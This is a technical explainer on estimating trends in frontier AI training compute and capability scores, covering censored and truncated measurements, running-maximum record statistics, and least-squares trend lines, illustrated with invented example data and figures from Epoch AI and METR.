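# Tracking trends in frontier AI training compute and capability with censored measurements

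## What is tracked, and what a censored measurement is

Frontier AI models are those at or near the top of the field when they are released. People who follow the field chart a few numbers for each model, such as the amount of computation used to train it or the difficulty of the tasks it can do. They use these charts to judge how far AI has come and how fast it is advancing, and forecasts of later systems often start from them.

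Some of the data behind the charts is missing or incomplete. Some developers do not publish how much compute they used. A test may also be too easy for the newest model, in which case its score gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. The conclusions a chart can support depend on how its makers handle these gaps, and the right method differs by type of gap.

### Three quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of operations rather than a rate per second. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes compute figures in *Data on AI Models*, a public database of more than 3,000 models. It takes the figures from publications where it can. Otherwise, its staff estimate them, either from the model's architecture and the quantity of training data or from the hardware and the length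 of the run. Epoch AI puts GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3×10²³ FLOP and its March 2023 successor, GPT-4, at 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

The time horizon measures a model's capability in human working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that curve crosses 50%. It does not directly measure how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

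A capability index gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks, and good results on the harder ones raise a model's score more. Epoch AI set the scale's zero and unit arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025). The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

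### Log slopes and doubling times

Compute and time horizons have grown by multiplication. On a linear axis, GPT-3's compute would stand at about one sixty-seventh of the height of GPT-4's, and everything before GPT-3 would be too close to zero to see. On a logarithmic axis, growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

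Errors in compute estimates are also multiplicative. Epoch AI grades its records as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. In base-10 logarithms, these are errors of about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 regardless of model size, which makes them easier to handle than errors that grow with each generation.

The log slope, *b*, is the slope of the straight line, measured as the rise in the base-10 logarithm per year. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power *b*, and the doubling time in years is log₁₀(2)/*b*, or about 0.301/*b*. A log slope of 0.6 gives growth of 10^0.6, or about 4x a year, and a doubling time of 0.301/0.6, or about half a year.

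| Log slope per year | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 0.4 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 4.0x | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |
| 0.9 | 7.9x | 4 months |

The conversion also works in reverse, from growth rate to slope. Epoch AI gives growth of 4.4x a year for training compute since 2010, in a copy of its database page from September 2025. The base-10 logarithm of 4.4 is 0.64, which gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and Epoch rounds this to six. Rounding a slope changes the doubling time more when the slope is small. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.2 and a doubling time of 21.3 months for the years before 2010, while the table above gives 18 months for that slope. Both are right because the paper's unrounded slope must have been close to 0.17.

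The index needs no logarithm, because it already rises roughly in a straight line over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found this linear rise even though its fitting procedure uses no dates. In the formula that links the index to benchmark scores, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so the index already behaves like a logarithm. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

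All of this assumes that equal distances on the axis stand for equal amounts of progress. The assumption is harmless for compute, since one operation counts the same as another, but open to dispute for capability. The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark results can establish an order among models but not the distances between them, which are needed to answer questions such as "How fast is AI progressing?" In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A steady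 log slope in the time horizon can thus occur even when ability rises unevenly, and the slope of any capability measure describes progress on that measure's own scale.

### Level, slope and scatter

The simplest description of such a trend has three parts:

value = level + slope × time + scatter

For compute and time horizons, the value is the base-10 logarithm of the measurement. For the index, it is the score itself. The level is the trend's value at time zero. The scatter is how far individual models fall from the trend line. It combines measurement errors with real differences between models, such as one developer training a larger system than another in the same month, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

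GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra illustrate the arithmetic. GPT-3 took 3×10²³ FLOP, which is 23.5 on the log scale. Google DeepMind released Gemini Ultra about three and a half years later, in December 2023. With GPT-3 as the level and a slope of 0.6, the line reaches 23.5 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 25.6 by then, or 4×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 25.7, so its scatter is 0.1. That is close for a line that starts from a single model, and much closer than the accuracy of most compute estimates would suggest.

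### Values known only in part

A measurement is censored when the analyst knows only that it lies above a limit, below a limit, or between two limits. The dataset still includes the model and its release date, but not the exact value of its training compute or capability.

A measurement is left-censored when it gives only an upper limit on the value. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The scores are exact, but the capability behind them is censored, because a score of 0% shows only that a model is below the lowest level the benchmark can detect.

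A value can also be censored at the high end of a scale, where only a lower limit is known. It is then right-censored. One example is a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". In May 2026, METR declared its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ceiling is the highest value that a test or a reporting rule can distinguish, and the headroom is the distance from the current frontier up to the ceiling. A model that answers every question on an easy benchmark correctly leaves no headroom, so a better model would get the same score.

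Interval-censored values have a limit on each side. Some regulatory frameworks use 10²³ FLOP as a threshold, and the European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on models above 10²⁵. If a developer discloses only that its model falls between the two, the base-10 log of its training compute is between 23 and 25, a hundredfold range in compute. That range is too wide to rank the model against its rivals, but it still excludes many possible values.

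Truncation loses more information than censoring, because cases beyond a limit are missing from the data entirely and the data don't show how many there were. For example, Epoch AI publishes a list of large-scale models that includes only those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Smaller models have no row at all, not even one marked "below 10²³". This can bias a trend as well as leave fewer points to estimate it from. Around the date when typical models reach the threshold, the list includes the models above it and omits those below it, so the early part of the trend looks too high and a line fitted to the list is too shallow.

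A value is missing when a model is publicly known but nobody has published or measured the quantity. For example, a developer may announce a new system without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI's charts omit such a model because they show only models with an estimate. Time horizons can also be missing. METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one, and attributed such gaps to its limited capacity. The reason for a gap matters because it affects which models are missing. If an evaluator runs out of time, the models it skips may be much like the rest, but if developers withhold figures for their largest models in particular, the missing values are at the frontier.

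Whether a model counts as missing or truncated can depend on what else the analyst knows. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if it has at least four benchmark results between 0.1 and 0.9 on a common scale from 0 to 1. A model that is too strong or too weak for nearly all its tests is therefore left out. An analyst with a full list of releases will see that the model's score is missing, but one who has only the published index won't know the model exists, so for that analyst it is truncated.

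### Seven invented models

The following table contains invented data for the training compute of seven frontier models released at half-year intervals. The true level at time zero is 25.0 and the true slope is 0.6 a year. Because the true line is known here, unlike with real models, we can measure any method's error.

| Model | Release (years) | Value (log₁₀ FLOP) | Compute (FLOP) | True line | Scatter |
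|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25.2 | 1.6×10²⁵ | 25.0 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1.0×10²⁵ | 25.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 1 | 25.9 | 7.9×10²⁵ | 25.6 | +0.3 |
| D | 1.5 | 25.7 | 5.0×10²⁵ | 25.9 | −0.2 |
| E | 2 | 26.2 | 1.6×10²⁶ | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| F | 2.5 | 26.7 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 26.5 | +0.2 |
| G | 3 | 26.6 | 4.0×10²⁶ | 26.8 | −0.2 |

The scatter is mild. Its largest value, 0.3, corresponds to a factor of two, which is less than the error Epoch AI allows in its most reliable class of records. Even so, three of the seven models are smaller than the one released just before them, while the trend rises throughout.

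The table also shows the difference between censoring and truncation. With a lower limit of 25.5, left-censoring keeps all seven rows but records A and B as "below 25.5". Truncation removes those two rows, so the series seems to begin in year 1 and nothing in the remaining five rows shows that A and B were released.

### Two trackers and three questions

A tracker is a rule that turns the available measurements into a current level and a growth rate. One kind follows the running maximum, the highest value measured up to each date, which rises only when a model sets a record. The other kind fits a straight line to several frontier models and takes the level and growth rate from that line. This requires a rule for choosing the models. Epoch AI uses a top-N rule with N = 10, which includes a model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

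For either tracker, we can ask what the current level is, how fast it is rising, and whether that rate has changed. For the invented models, the true level at year 3 is 26.8, rising by 0.6 a year, and the rate has not changed. The largest value in the table is 26.7 and the latest is 26.6, so neither gives the true level.

A tracker can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times on which METR's horizons are based. METR averages only the successful human attempts. Counting the failed attempts too raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. This is possible because the trend is a line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. Multiplying every horizon by 1.4 adds 0.15 to every log value, which raises the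 whole line without changing its slope. An error that grew or shrank from one model generation to the next would change the slope.

A break is a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes. METR reported one in November 2026 after an investigation inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. "Roughly linear" may therefore no longer describe that developer's models. The interval is wider than it looks when converted to yearly growth factors. If a compute trend of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year steepened by the same proportions, growth of 4x a year would become about 14x at the central estimate, 8x at the lower end and 48x at the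 upper.

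## The highest value so far: how a running maximum behaves

A model sets a record when its value exceeds every earlier one, and by convention the first model in a series counts as a record too. Between records the running maximum, the highest value so far, stays flat, so its graph looks like a staircase. The seven invented models produce four records:

| Model | Release (years) | Value | Running maximum | Record? |
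|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25.2 | 25.2 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.2 | no |
| C | 1 | 25.9 | 25.9 | yes |
| D | 1.5 | 25.7 | 25.9 | no |
| E | 2 | 26.2 | 26.2 | yes |
| F | 2.5 | 26.7 | 26.7 | yes |
| G | 3 | 26.6 | 26.7 | no |

The growth rate estimated from the staircase depends on the method. From end to end, the staircase rises by 1.5 in three years, a slope of 0.50 a year. A line fitted to the four records alone has a slope of 0.556. Both are somewhat below the true slope of 0.6. The end-to-end figure also depends heavily on when it is calculated. Just before F's release it was 1.0 over 2.5 years, or 0.40, and on the day of the release it became 1.5 over 2.5 years, or 0.60. A single model raised the apparent growth from 2.5x to 4x a year.

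Every record in the table lies on or above the true line, and every other model lies below it. A model tends to set a record when it is unusually large for its date or when its estimate is too high. The maximum therefore tends to be too high just after a record and then falls behind as the trend rises. F was 0.2 above the true line at its release, and half a year later the maximum was 0.1 below the line.

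### How often records occur

New records can occur without any progress. Suppose that each new model is an independent draw from one unchanging, continuous distribution, so that ties cannot occur. The largest of the first n models is equally likely to be any of them, so the nth model is a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution. Krug's *Records in a changing world* adds these probabilities to get the average number of records among n models, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.577 for large n. The average is 2.6 records for seven models and only 5.2 for a hundred.

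Four records in seven models is above that average but unremarkable. Of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven values, 932 contain at least four records, so a series with no trend would have that many 18% of the time. The size of the rise is much better evidence of a trend than the number of records, since the maximum rose by 1.5 while the scatter stayed within 0.3.

Without a trend, the waits between records become very long. After n models, the chance that none of the next m sets a record is n/(n + m), because this happens only when the largest of all n + m values is among the first n. After seven models, there is an even chance that none of the next seven sets a record. This probability falls so slowly as m grows that the average wait is infinite.

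Steady improvement changes the record rate. In the linear drift model, each value is a trend that rises by a fixed amount with each release, plus independent random scatter. Wergen (2012) recounts in *Records in stochastic processes* that Ballerini and Resnick introduced this model in the 1980s and proved that the record rate settles at a constant above zero if the scatter has a finite mean. Old AI models fall so far behind the trend that a new one only has to beat the most recent few, so its chance of setting a record stops depending on how many came before.

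The constant is usually hard to calculate, but it has a simple form if the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. The long-run record rate is then

P = 1 − e^(−c/b)

where *c* is the gain per release and *b* measures the width of the scatter (about 0.78 of its standard deviation). For the invented models, *c* is 0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.2, *b* is about 0.156 and 85% of releases should set records. In the table only three of the six releases after A did so, because their scatter happens to alternate between high and low.

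*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) also gives the exact probability that each release is a record under Gumbel scatter, before the rate of records has settled. Suppose the trend is still 0.6 a year but developers release 20 models a year, so *c* is only 0.03. The fifth model is a record with probability 0.28, against 0.20 without a trend. For the twentieth model, the probabilities are 0.18 with the trend and 0.05 without it. So early in a series, we can hardly tell a rising field from a stagnant one by the frequency of records.

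The linear drift model assumes that one developer's lucky result does not help the next release. Developers do build on earlier work, and a random walk with drift takes this to the opposite extreme, with each value equal to the previous one plus a fixed gain and a random step. Records also keep arriving at a positive long-run rate in this model, according to *Skewness tunes the small-drift record rate of random walks and Lévy flights* (2026). For normally distributed steps and a small gain, the paper quotes a numerical result for this rate of about 1.39 times the gain divided by the standard deviation of a step. With a gain of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about a fifth of releases would set records, close to the 17.5% that the linear drift formula gives for the same numbers.

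### More competitors, higher maximum

A running maximum also rises when more developers compete, even if the average model gets no better. Yang studied this effect in 1975 to explain why Olympic records fell so often. In his model, each Games draws a new batch of athletes from an unchanging distribution, and the chance that the batch contains a new record equals its share of all athletes so far. If each batch is *a* times as large as the last, this chance approaches (a − 1)/a. Yang estimated that the population grew by about 8% between Games, which gives a chance of only 7%, so he concluded that population growth could not explain the frequent records. Krug notes that this result led Ballerini and Resnick to study improving populations instead.

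The value of *a* could be much larger for AI. If the number of new frontier models doubled every year, each year's batch would have about an even chance of setting a record even if the typical model did not improve.

The expected maximum also rises with the number of models. If the scatter is normally distributed, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 models and 1.87 for 20. The following table converts these distances into compute for a standard deviation of 0.2 log units.

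| Number of models | Expected maximum above the mean (standard deviations) | In log units | As a multiple of typical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 1.7x |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 2.0x |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 2.4x |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.43 | 2.7x |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.49 | 3.1x |

Going from 10 models to 20 raises the highest value by 0.066 log units, or about 16% more compute, even though the underlying trend hasn't changed. That is less than six weeks of growth at a slope of 0.6 log units a year. But if the doubling happened within a year, comparing that year's best model with the previous year's would give a slope of about 0.67 instead of 0.60, or growth of 4.6x a year instead of 4x. Each further doubling of the number of models adds a little less.

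A wider spread has a similar effect. If some developers take larger risks while the average stays the same, the best results improve and the worst decline, but only the improvement affects the maximum. Krug shows that for normal scatter whose width grows as a power of time, the expected number of records grows as (ln n)² instead of ln n. So a run of new records can come from a rising average, a larger field or a wider spread, and these causes can't be distinguished from the maximum alone.

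### How the maximum responds to a new record

Suppose that an eighth model, released at year 3.5, has a value of 28.0. The running maximum jumps from 26.7 to 28.0, a twentyfold increase in compute. The current level estimated from a line fitted through all eight models would rise by much less. The slope of the line through the records alone increases from 0.556 to 0.747, or from 3.6x a year to 5.6x. The new model is 0.9 above the true line, which is at 27.1 on that date.

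If the next model arrives at year 4 with a value of 27.4, it lies exactly on the true line and does not change the maximum. Typical models will not reach 28.0 until year 5. Anyone who tracks only the maximum would see a jump followed by eighteen months of no growth, although the underlying trend never changed. In general, a record above the trend keeps the maximum flat for about its distance from the trend divided by the slope, here 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 years.

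Now suppose that 28.0 was an error and the eighth model's true value was 27.1. The maximum stays too high until someone corrects the error or another model exceeds 28.0. An equal error in the other direction would matter far less. If the eighth model's figure had been 26.2, the maximum would have stayed at 26.7, which is 0.4 too low, and the model at 27.4 would have corrected it half a year later.

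Because of this asymmetry, the highest measured value tends to be one with a positive error. Ten models from the same period might have a total scatter of 0.2, with half of the variance from real differences and half from measurement error. The highest measured value would then be 0.31 above the mean on average, and half of that gap would be error. The compute figure for the apparent leader would typically be about 40% too high, even though the errors average zero across all ten models.

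Capability scores have the same problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish their most flattering results. To limit the bias, it adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. A single inflated score can set a record, even though a few of them would hardly change an average over many models.

Extreme records can change the estimated growth rate of training compute. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of the time, mostly to generate Go games for training. When Epoch AI included them in its fit of the ten largest models at each date, estimated growth after the start of 2018 was 3.3x a year, compared with 4.2x without them. Lohn (2023) counted only models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute, a rule that Epoch AI considers more sensitive to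 outliers than its own. After an enormous training run, this rule excludes ordinary frontier models until their compute approaches the new record.

A slowdown shows up in the running maximum only as a longer wait for the next record, and whether a wait is long depends on the usual gap between records. Under Gumbel scatter with a steady trend, records at different releases are independent events, and the chance of going a time *T* without one is e^(−sT/b), where *s* is the slope per year. This chance does not depend on the number of releases per year. With a slope of 0.6 and the same scatter as before, a gap lasts longer than six months 15% of the time and longer than a year 2% of the time. If the slope halves to 0.3, these chances rise to 38% and 15%. Six months without a record is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown, but a full year would be fairly good evidence unless the last record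 was an outlier like the model at 28.0.

### Lead changes on the Epoch Capabilities Index

On the ECI, GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

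Seventeen changes by the end of June 2026 also average one every seven weeks. If a new leader were equally likely to appear in any week, the median stay would be about 70% of the average, or five weeks. The actual leads were thus more even in length than chance would produce, though 17 is a small number. This fits simulations by Franke and colleagues, in which one record tended to make another less likely soon afterward under several kinds of scatter other than Gumbel. Developers may also time their releases to respond to a rival's.

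The Decoder gives two possible explanations for GPT-4's long lead. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that took rivals a year to match, or competition may have increased since then. Both would produce the same staircase in the running maximum. To weigh them, an analyst needs the scores of models that failed to take the lead in 2023, which this measure discards.

Many recent lead changes were also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Each model in the following table scored higher than the one above it. When two models came out on the same day, the table includes only the higher-scoring one. All are from OpenAI except Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro.

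| Model | Release | ECI score | Confidence interval | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 147.3–156.3 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.48 | 147.4–157.3 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.43 | 150.9–160.4 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.72 | 152.2–161.4 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.85 | 153.8–164.1 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.91 | 155.4–165.5 | 2.06 |
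| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.29 | 158.4–170.3 | 3.38 |

The intervals in this table from Epoch AI are 9 to 12 points wide, and no gain exceeds 3.4 points. The scores may share some of this uncertainty, so their order can still be informative even though the intervals overlap. But a half-point gain is too small to say with confidence that GPT-5 Pro was more capable than GPT-5. Near misses are just as uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 in June 2026, 0.29 below GPT-5.5 Pro, so it did not raise the running maximum.

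The list of records can change even when nobody retests a model. The index comes from one joint fit to all the benchmark results, so new data can shift the scores of old models. In an earlier edition of the table, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and GPT-5.2, which came out three weeks later, at 152.03, so GPT-5.2 did not set a record. In the later edition, Gemini 3 Pro is at 153.43 and GPT-5.2 is at 153.75, so GPT-5.2 did set a record. The drop in Gemini 3 Pro's score also lowered the running maximum for late November 2025.

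Ties also need a rule. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 both score 147.10. A strong record must beat the old value, while a weak record need only equal it, so Grok 4's July 2025 score could count only as a weak record. Rounding creates ties, and the choice between strong and weak records can matter. Wergen describes American weather stations that recorded temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit. The rounding changed the number of heat records enough to have potentially hidden an effect of global warming.

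One remedy is to count only δ-records, values that beat all earlier ones by at least δ. With δ at one point, GPT-5 Pro would drop out of the table above. A margin that allowed for the full width of the intervals would remove every step in the table, even though GPT-5.5 Pro scored more than 11 points above GPT-5. The maximum can therefore show substantial progress over nine months even when the individual changes of lead are doubtful.

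### Curves fitted to a running maximum

Some analysts fit a curve to the running maximum. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did so for five benchmarks, with data up to December 2025. He calls the running maximum the "frontier envelope" and fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, which level off at an upper limit. He chooses among them using the AIC, a measure of fit that adds a penalty for every free parameter. A lower AIC is better.

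| Benchmark | Subject | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Upper limit of the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |
| HumanEval | programming | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

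Three of the five choices rest on differences of about one point in AIC, which is too little to show which shape fits better. For the other two, the line fits clearly better on MATH and an S-shape on GPQA Diamond. The limit of 104% for HumanEval is impossible because scores cannot exceed 100%, and Krakauer reads it as a sign that the benchmark had not yet levelled off.

The small number of points weakens even the clearer results. Each S-shaped curve has four free parameters but is fitted to only seven to ten points. Statisticians often correct the AIC for samples this small. If the size of the scatter counts as one more parameter, the correction adds 30 to the AIC of the logistic curve for GPQA Diamond and only 6 to that of the line, so the line becomes the preferred fit. With the same correction, the line would be preferred on all five benchmarks. This shows that seven to ten record scores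 reveal little about the shape of a trend, not that the trend is linear, since a line must eventually pass 100%.

The fits also assume that the points scatter independently around the curve. A running maximum breaks this assumption, because one lucky score raises every later point until another model beats it. Krakauer describes frontier performance as having "increased monotonically" on every major benchmark, but a running maximum by definition never falls. A statistical method can account for this structure by treating the models that set no record as censored, with values known only to lie below the maximum.

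Analysts more often fit a straight line to record-setting models than a curve. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the models that were the most capable at their release and found a rise of 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Their ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of growth at that rate, so modest errors could reorder the top of the list and change which models enter the fit. A slope fitted to only a few leading models is very uncertain. For example, Epoch AI estimated growth of 10.9x a year from OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, with a 90% confidence interval from 4x to 63x.

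### When the maximum is the right measure

Despite these faults, the running maximum shows what exists now, which a trend line cannot. If the eighth invented model really did use 10²⁸ FLOP, a trend line at 27.1 understates the most compute anyone has used by a factor of eight. This matters for risk because a single system with a dangerous capability is enough to cause harm, even if the average model is far less capable. Legal thresholds such as 10²⁵ FLOP also apply to individual models.

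The maximum also requires no rule for how many models count as frontier models and no assumption about the shape of the trend, and any number of small releases leaves it unchanged. It can use a lower limit directly, since if one model's time horizon is at least 16 hours, the maximum is too. If the measurements are accurate, missing models can only make the maximum too low.

Growth estimated from record holders isn't always misleading, either. Gemini Ultra lay close to the line extended from GPT-3, and Epoch AI found that other record-breaking models, including Google's PaLM and GPT-4, also lay near such a line. Epoch AI's extrapolation at 4x a year gave 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, about half of what GPT-4 used.

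Measuring "what exists" still requires choosing a date for each model. Epoch AI lists o3 with a publication date of December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date of April 16, 2025. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so o1's lead of more than three months depends on counting o3 from its release. If o3 counts from its announcement, the lead lasted a few weeks at most. The release date suits a comparison of products that people can use, but the announcement date is more relevant to risk because the more capable model already existed by then.

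## Lines fitted through several frontier models

A line fitted to several frontier models makes use of the models that the running maximum discards. The usual method is least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. The slope of that line is

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where *t* is a model's release date, *y* is its value on the log scale, t̄ and ȳ are the averages over the models in the fit, and Σ means adding up over those models. The line always passes through the point (t̄, ȳ). For the seven invented models, the averages are 1.5 years and 25.9.

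| Model | t − t̄ | y − ȳ | Product | (t − t̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.7 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| F | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| G | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| Sum | | | 3.95 | 7.00 |

The fitted slope is 3.95/7 = 0.564, or growth of 3.7x a year, compared with a true slope of 0.6, or 4x a year. At year 3 the line's value is 25.9 + 0.564 × 1.5 = 26.75, which is closer to the true level of 26.8 than either the highest or the latest value is.

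### Leverage

A model's influence on the slope depends on how far its release date is from the average date. Model D was released on the average date, so changing its value doesn't affect the slope. Model G was released 1.5 years later, so each 0.1 added to its value raises the slope by 0.1 × 1.5/7, or about 0.02.

Leverage measures how strongly a point pulls the line towards itself. It is the share of any change in a model's value that appears in the line's height at that model's date:

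leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

The eighth model, released at year 3.5, has a value of 28.0. The line through the first seven models reaches 27.03 at that date, so the new model is 0.97 above it. With eight models, the leverage of the last one is 1/8 + 1.75²/10.5 = 0.417. The new line therefore rises by 41.7% of the gap, to 27.43, while the running maximum rises by 1.3. The slope increases from 0.564 to 0.726, which raises the estimated growth rate from 3.7x to 5.3x a year.

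The line is now 0.33 above the true level, while the maximum is 0.9 above it. However, the error in the line's slope has grown, from 0.04 too low to 0.13 too high. A model 0.97 above the line at year 1.5 would instead have left the slope unchanged and raised the whole line by only 0.12. The newest model affects the slope more because it is always at the end of the series, where leverage is highest.

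The effect shrinks as more models are added. A ninth model at year 4 with a value of 27.4, exactly on the true line, lowers the slope to 0.673 and puts the fitted level at 27.65. Longer series are also steadier, because the last of *n* evenly spaced models has a leverage of roughly 4/*n* when *n* is large. That is about 9% for 45 models, the number that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used to estimate the growth of training costs.

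### Which models to include

A line through the four record-setting models has a slope of 0.556, almost the same as the line through all seven. But at year 3 it is at 26.90 instead of 26.75, which is about 40% more compute. Selecting models for high values of the quantity being tracked tends to pick those with positive scatter, so the line through them overestimates the field's typical level.

The slope changes too if the selection becomes stricter or looser over time. Under a top-N rule that starts with an empty list, the first N models all qualify, however small they are. Later models must compete with everything before them, and if the number of releases grows, a smaller share of them gets in. The line then rises faster than the typical model does. (For the invented data, a top-2 rule would admit all seven models, because none ranked lower than second at its release.)

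Epoch AI's earlier rule counted a model as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on the log scale, for a two-year window. On the data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 3.7x a year under this rule and 5.3x under its newer top-10 rule. The 90% confidence intervals, 3.4x to 4.0x and 4.9x to 5.7x, do not overlap. Two lines with these slopes that started together in 2010 would differ by a factor of about 150 after fourteen years.

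Cottier and colleagues saw a similar effect in training costs. They compared the top-10 rule with three alternatives, and only one gave a clearly different result. Selecting the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend produced a flatter line, because that rule's floor is too flat and leaves out many early models. When the floor runs parallel to the trend of all models, a line fitted to the models above it takes on that trend's slope, even if the largest models are growing faster.

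They also prefer top-N because its result depends only on whether the database contains the largest models. A rule based on averages or percentiles also depends on how many small models the database's staff happened to record.

Another option is to include every notable model. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, gathered more than 1,000 citations or had many users. Including all of these models gives far more data, but their training compute varies enormously. The notable models of 2023 include both GPT-4 and Swift, a robotics system trained with about one four-hundred-millionth as much compute. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024. A later Epoch AI fit to 428 notable models gave 4.7x a year, although the headline on the same page gives 4.4x. These rates are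 for the typical notable model, and the compute used for the largest models can grow faster or slower.

An analyst can also follow a single company, which removes the effect of new competitors joining the field but leaves a small sample. For models that ranked in the top ten among their own developer's releases, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta. The interval for OpenAI's estimate runs from 2.5x to 10.2x.

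Selecting models by type can also mislead. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as at the frontier. Most of the difference came from catching up, because early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of the time. After they reached the frontier around mid-2020, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5x a year.

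Epoch AI's 2024 study defined "frontier" models as the ten largest at release, while its current database page counts only the top five. The choice has little effect on the slope in the older data, where training compute grew by about 5.3x a year for both groups, but a line fitted to the top five is higher.

### Epoch AI's 2024 compute study

The 5.3x figure comes from a single line fitted through all the top-10 models from 2010 to May 2024. To test whether the growth rate had changed, Epoch AI also fitted a line with one change of slope, a line with both a change of slope and a jump, and a hyperbola, which would mean ever-faster growth. It compared the fits using the BIC, which works much like the AIC, so lower is better. It did this both with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

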